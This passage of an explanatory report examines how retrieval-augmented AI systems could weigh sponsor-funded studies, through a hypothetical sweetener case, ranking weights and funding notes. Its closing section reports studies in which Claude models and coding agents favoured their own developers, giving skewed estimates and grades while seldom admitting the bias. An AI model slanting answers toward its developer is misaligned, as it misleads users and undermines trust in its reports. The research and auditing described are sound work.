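| Grouping | The funder behind each study | Count the maker's three studies as one | An answer from four sources | 79%, or 50% with funding notes as well |
| Telling the user | The same funding facts | Add them to the answer | An answer that names the maker | Depends on the user |

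Exclusion and ranking give the same figure because both leave the two publicly funded studies and the institute's study, which the system treats as independent. The 60% figure for funding notes depends on the maker's studies not sharing a flaw. If they all used the same insensitive test, 50% would be more accurate.

### Excluding sources

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built a system that leaves out less reliable sources. It first collects every source's answers to a set of factual questions and treats the most common answer to each as correct. It scores the sources by how often they agreed with those answers, gives more weight to the answers of higher-scoring sources, and repeats the process until the scores settle. To answer a user, it works down from the most reliable source and uses only the first four with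 relevant information. With 1,000 simulated sources, the system answered 76.8% of questions correctly, compared with 78.0% when it consulted every source, and processed 99% less text.

The scores were also roughly right for real people. Fact-checkers had rated 16.5% of one politician's collected claims as true, and the system estimated 17.5%. For another politician, the fact-checkers' figure was 60.6% and the system's was 53.9%. News outlets had covered those claims widely, but Hwang and colleagues warn that the method is hard to apply to specialised topics, where there are few references to check against.

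Sponsors often work on such topics, and they can pay for studies that agree with each other. Five of the six studies found that the sweetener does no harm. If all the checking questions were about the sweetener, the system would treat that answer as correct and give its lowest score to the study that found harm.

Excluding funders by name would avoid this mistake but discard sound evidence. In the United States and the European Union, a company that wants approval for a new food additive has to supply safety data, so regulators would often have little to assess without industry studies. Exclusion also discards a company's evidence against itself. If one of the maker's declared studies had found harm, a reader with funding notes should, under the earlier assumptions, be only about 6% confident that the sweetener is safe, while a system that had deleted the maker's studies would remain at 56%.

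### Lowering their rank

A source that is ranked lower can still be used if the search finds nothing better. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiplied each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type. They set the weights by judgement: 0.95 for a peer-reviewed article, 0.90 for a government source, 0.70 for an organisation's report, 0.50 for a blog and 0.35 for an unknown source.

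A test of this approach used ten questions and 120 health documents, ten of which made false or misleading claims. The share of relevant documents among the top five results rose from 48% to 72%. The average number of misleading documents in the top five fell only from 1.6 to 1.4, although all ten carried low-weight labels, and for two of the questions the number rose. Misleading documents with falsely respectable labels were harder to suppress. Ten questions are too few for firm conclusions.

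None of these weights depends on funding, so the ghostwritten glyphosate review would have received the full 0.95 before its retraction. The next table adds an invented weight of 0.6 for studies that declare company money, and invented scores for how well each study matches the user's question. The institute's study counts as an organisation's report, and the others count as peer-reviewed articles.

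| Study | Match with the question | After the weight for type | After the weight for declared company money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's first declared study | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Maker's second declared study | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Research centre's study | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Institute's study | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Public study that found no harm | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Public study that found harm | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

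If the model reads only the top three studies, it starts with only the maker's, and weighting by type does not change that. The funding weight pushes the two declared studies to the bottom but leaves the research centre's study in first place because it does not mention the maker. If a records search traced the centre's money, its study would fall to 0.47 and the institute's study would take the free place, although nobody knows who paid for the institute's study.

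Weighting sources by type also favours organisations that can afford to look official. An institute's report gets twice the weight of an unknown source, while a patient's blog post about a new side effect starts at 0.50. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also simulated updating the weights with feedback after each question. Government sources rose from 0.90 to 0.995. Blogs stayed at 0.50 because none reached the top five, so feedback could not raise their weight. Schuster and colleagues, who found that models prefer government sources, caution that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the official view.

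### A note for the model to read

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, rated each document's credibility as high, medium or low and gave the model this rating along with the text. One of their tests had 480 multiple-choice questions about the news. Between half and three-quarters of the articles supplied for each question were fakes that supported a wrong answer, which the researchers rated as low credibility.

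| Model | Correct without marks | Correct with marks | Correct with marks, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 23% | 41% | Not trained |
| Llama 2 70B | 43% | 28% | Not trained |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 32% | 61% |

The marks helped two of these models and made the largest Llama worse. Training on about 15,000 examples with marks helped much more than the marks alone. All these models are now old, and newer ones may need less training. But Wu and colleagues got only small gains by reminding models about incentives, so a note by itself may not be enough.

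A single score also hides the reason for it. Pan and colleagues rated each document's relevance on three levels, lowered that rating if the document was out of date, and then used the lower of that rating and the source's reliability rating as the score. If company funding counted as low reliability, a recent, well-run trial would get the same score as fake news. The score would not show whether the finding suits the company that paid for the trial, as a finding of no harm would. A sentence such as "The sweetener's maker paid for this study, which found no harm" would preserve that information.

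The institute's study needs a note too, because a model may take a missing note as a sign of independence. With notes and grouping, the reader is 50% confident that the sweetener is safe. That confidence should be 35% if the maker secretly paid the institute and 61% if the institute is independent. The note should therefore state that nobody has found the funder and list the records searched, since funding databases miss many payments.

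### Counting a shared funder once

Grouping addresses the repetition that swayed Schuster's models. Merging identical claims into one table largely prevented the effect, but real documents are rarely identical. Schuster and colleagues therefore also trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a claim was repeated.

When the model had been trained and was told to consider credibility, repeating a social media claim shifted its preference by 7 percentage points instead of 33. In a separate comparison between a government office and a table with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the office. The training used exact copies, so these results do not show that a model would recognise three differently worded studies as one company's work.

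Grouping by funder can also go too far. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds tens of thousands of research projects, and counting them as one source would discard most of what they found. The NIH usually gains nothing from a particular answer, and different teams propose the studies. The maker's three studies belong together because one company chose to fund them all and benefits from the same result. A system therefore needs data on what the funder gains and how much control it has over the research, as well as its name.

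Grouping studies by funder does not by itself discount them for the funder's interest in the result. If the maker's three studies count as one independent study, the reader is still 79% confident that the sweetener is safe. That confidence falls to 50% when the system also accounts for who paid.

### Telling the user

The system can also give the user the funding facts. An answer about the sweetener might read:

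"The evidence is mixed. Of two publicly funded studies, one found harm and the other did not. Three more studies found no harm, but the sweetener's maker paid for all of them, one through a research centre. A sixth study, whose funder is unknown, also found no harm."

Showing users who funded a source lets them judge the evidence without requiring the developer to choose a weight. Wong and colleagues argue that patients would probably want to know about clear biases in a source. It is less certain that the information would change their minds. A line or two about funding had no clear effect on the French and Dutch doctors who read drug-trial abstracts, so a small label beside a link may also have little effect. The funder is harder to miss when it is named in the same sentence as the finding.

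Mistakes matter more here than at the other four points because a wrong sentence tells the public that a named scientist took money, which is worse than a wrong weight hiding a good study. A system that relied on InfluenceMapper, the tool that reads disclosures, would often make this mistake unless someone checked the author grants the tool reported.

The wording should claim only what the record shows. A reader can check a statement such as "The centre received $200,000 from the maker in 2024, according to its tax return", and the centre can correct it. Calling the centre "an industry front" would need more evidence than a payment. A developer would also need to give people a way to report errors, and to remove those errors from stored notes as well as from the answer where someone noticed them.

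### Why penalising disclosure rewards concealment

Any discount for declared funding gives sponsors a reason not to declare it. Suppose 60 of every 100 studies are independent, 20 have a declared company sponsor, and 20 have an undeclared one. With the probabilities used for the sweetener, a reader who sees a finding of no harm would be 55% confident of safety if the study has a declared sponsor and 68% confident if it has no funding statement.

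If every sponsor responds by hiding its funding, the 68% falls to 65%, as in the earlier example, and each sponsor still gains ten points by doing so.

Developers could reduce this gain by making silence about funding less valuable. Suppose that 50 of the 60 independent teams sign a checkable statement of who paid them. The studies without a statement then come from ten independent teams and 40 sponsored ones, and a finding of no harm from that group deserves only 58% confidence. A sponsor would gain three percentage points by hiding its funding, which may not justify the risk of a scandal. But a sponsor who signed a false statement and wasn't caught would get the 75% that an independent study deserves, so this works only if someone checks the statements and penalises false ones.

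A blunt version of this rule would be unfair to authors whose journals never ask about funding or never pass the answer on to databases. A system should therefore distinguish a missing funding statement from a statement that the authors had no sponsor. It could also restore some weight to a study with a declared sponsor if the researchers registered their plan in advance and released the data. Declaring a sponsor would then reduce a study's weight by less, and companies would have a reason to do research that outsiders can check.

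### How sponsors could adapt

A sponsor who learns the rules can look for ways around them. The sweetener's maker could send its money to the research centre through a donor-advised fund, which would hide the link that grouping relies on. It could also divide the money among three centres with different names. If weights depended on a document's type, it could publish a press release as an institute's report and double the weight it receives.

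If a system lowers the rank of anyone with company money, the maker could also use that crude rule against its critics by giving a small grant to the university department that found harm. The system would then demote the only study that threatened the product. Checking whether a result suits the funder would prevent this.

Sponsors could also influence retrieval through user feedback. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that raises or lowers each source's score based on this feedback. Most people who ask about a sweetener cannot tell whether the answer was right, and the maker's staff could approve every answer that favoured the product. A blockchain cannot detect such dishonest feedback, although it can protect the scores from later tampering.

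Keeping the rules secret would make them harder to exploit, but honest publishers couldn't find out why their pages had disappeared. A developer could instead publish the principles and the correction procedure and keep the exact weights private.

### Whether the same rules should apply to every funder

The examples so far involve a company, but governments, unions, law firms and campaign foundations also pay for research. Each could gain from an answer about the sweetener.

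| Funder | Finding that would suit it |
|---|---|
| The sweetener's maker | No harm |
| A sugar producer | Harm |
| A law firm suing the maker | Harm |
| A union at the maker's factory | No harm to consumers, which protects jobs, but perhaps harm to workers, which helps it demand better protection |
| A government | No harm if it wants to export the sweetener, harm if it wants to protect its sugar growers |
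| A foundation that campaigns against food additives | Harm |

The main argument for symmetry is that hidden interests work the same way whoever has them. A rule that covered only companies would miss the Hanover Institute, which Israel's government pays for, and the law firm, which could earn a great deal from a finding of harm. A developer that treated companies as suspect and foundations as neutral would be taking a side in many political disputes, and people on the other side would have good reason to distrust its model's answers.

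The argument against treating all funders alike is that their stakes and records differ. The maker could lose its whole business if the sweetener is harmful, while the union would lose some jobs and the foundation would lose one of several campaigns. An American court found that cigarette companies had deceived the public for half a century, and no similar ruling covers funders in general. The large studies of the funding effect also measure company funding. Cochrane's synthesis gives no figure for unions, law firms or foundations, though their effect could be large even if nobody has measured it.

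Developers can accommodate both arguments by asking the same questions about every funder and allowing different answers. What does the funder gain if people believe this result? Could it stop the researchers from publishing? How often have its earlier claims turned out to be wrong? A strong record of deception would justify a larger discount for a tobacco company than for a cancer charity, but it should not count against an unrelated gearbox company.

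A developer can test whether its system applies the questions evenly. It could give the system two versions of the same study, one funded by the maker that finds no harm and one funded by the foundation that finds harm. If the system mentions the funding only for the first version, the difference needs a justification that would persuade someone who supports the maker.

### What developers' published rules say

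OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) highlights two commitments that bear on sources with a stake in the answer. OpenAI will not use system messages, its standing instructions to a model, to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It also intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. The first commitment does not cover products that other companies build on OpenAI's models, where objectivity is a default that explicit instructions can override.

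On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty and transparency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty and transparency as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. On that reading, a model that had seen a relevant funding line should not conceal it. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the two versions and judges them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI acknowledged in March that its models did not yet fully follow the Spec.

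The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution tells its model Claude to be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites. It also asks Claude to be as candid about Anthropic's conduct and products as about anyone else's.

Google's guidelines for the people who rate its search results address conflicts of interest more directly. In the September 2025 edition, Google asks raters to find out who is responsible for a website and what independent sources say about it. It warns that a product review by the manufacturer or a paid influencer is less trustworthy because of the conflict of interest. Google uses the ratings to help test its ranking systems, but they do not directly change a page's rank.

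These rules would help with an anonymous website or a maker's review of its own sweetener. They give little guidance on the research centre's study, which is in a respectable journal and names a funder that sounds independent. OpenAI's commitments limit what OpenAI may do to an answer, but the maker influences the answer through a page the system retrieves.

### The developer's own interests

AI companies fund research about AI, and their chatbots select which of that research to show users. A user who asks whether governments should regulate AI more strictly may get an answer from a chatbot made by a company that the regulation would affect.

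*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favour their developers. In one test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. The researchers changed only the company's name. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against its developer, Google. Claude's answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely acknowledged its effect on the estimate.

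In another of their tests, which is closer to retrieval, a user considering a less interesting job at another company asked for research papers on how much an interesting job matters. The answers varied with the companies involved, in a pattern similar to the investment test. Most models never mentioned a bias, though Claude Fable 5 often pointed out a possible conflict when the offer came from Anthropic. A user who received only the list of papers could not tell that another company's name would have changed the advice.

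The researchers also had coding agents grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o. OpenAI's agent, Codex, did the reverse on one of two sets of answers. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex.

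Betley and colleagues warn against using these results to rank developers. They designed most of the tests by trying them on Claude first, which made Claude's biases easier to find, and many of the effects were small. The results still show that a fair-sounding rule does not guarantee fair behaviour.

A model's instructions may contribute to such biases. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models associated a company more strongly with "good" when researchers assigned them the identity of that company's model. The differences between identities were large, exceeding one standard deviation. Developers usually give chatbots such an identity. However, word associations are only indirect evidence of how a model would treat a research paper.

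Company ties are also common in the research that these models retrieve. Bosten and Kleinberg found that, of 58,687 papers on language technology published from 2000 to 2024, 27.65% had at least one author who listed a company affiliation. In 2024 the share was more than one in three. They counted only affiliations, so a professor with a company grant would not be counted. The main conferences in the field did not require a conflict-of-interest statement, although journals often ask the same authors for one.

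Policy articles can have the same gap. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines a 2024 article by 17 authors who wanted strong evidence of risk before governments adopted far-reaching AI rules. Five of them, including Meta's vice-president of AI research and co-founders of several AI companies, had company ties that the article did not disclose. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them.

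Casper and colleagues favour rules requiring companies to reveal more about AI's risks, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in the article. Their evidence is easy to check, because the five authors' roles were public elsewhere. The omission does not make the article's argument for strong evidence wrong, and Casper and colleagues reported no such ties for 12 of the authors. But a model that retrieved only the article would get just a list of university researchers.

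The funding of an AI benchmark was hidden more completely. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models, without disclosing that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch AI disclosed the funding on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced a record score on the test. In January 2025 it said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure, and admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. This does not show that the score was false, but people comparing models needed to know about it.

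Some researchers now disclose much more. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a checklist for disclosing ties to any company with a financial interest in language models. It covers grants, free computing power or model access, past jobs, shares and relatives who work there, whether or not the authors think these affected the research. The authors reported that no AI company had supported them, that one of them worked for the bank NatWest, and that a Swiss public grant had paid about $70 for access to models.

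A chatbot could use a funding statement only if its retrieval system kept it, and the chatbot's developer would still decide how much weight to give it. Outside auditors could test that decision by adapting Betley's method. They would give the chatbot the same AI safety study several times, changing only the stated funder (the chatbot's developer, a rival or a public body), and compare the answers.
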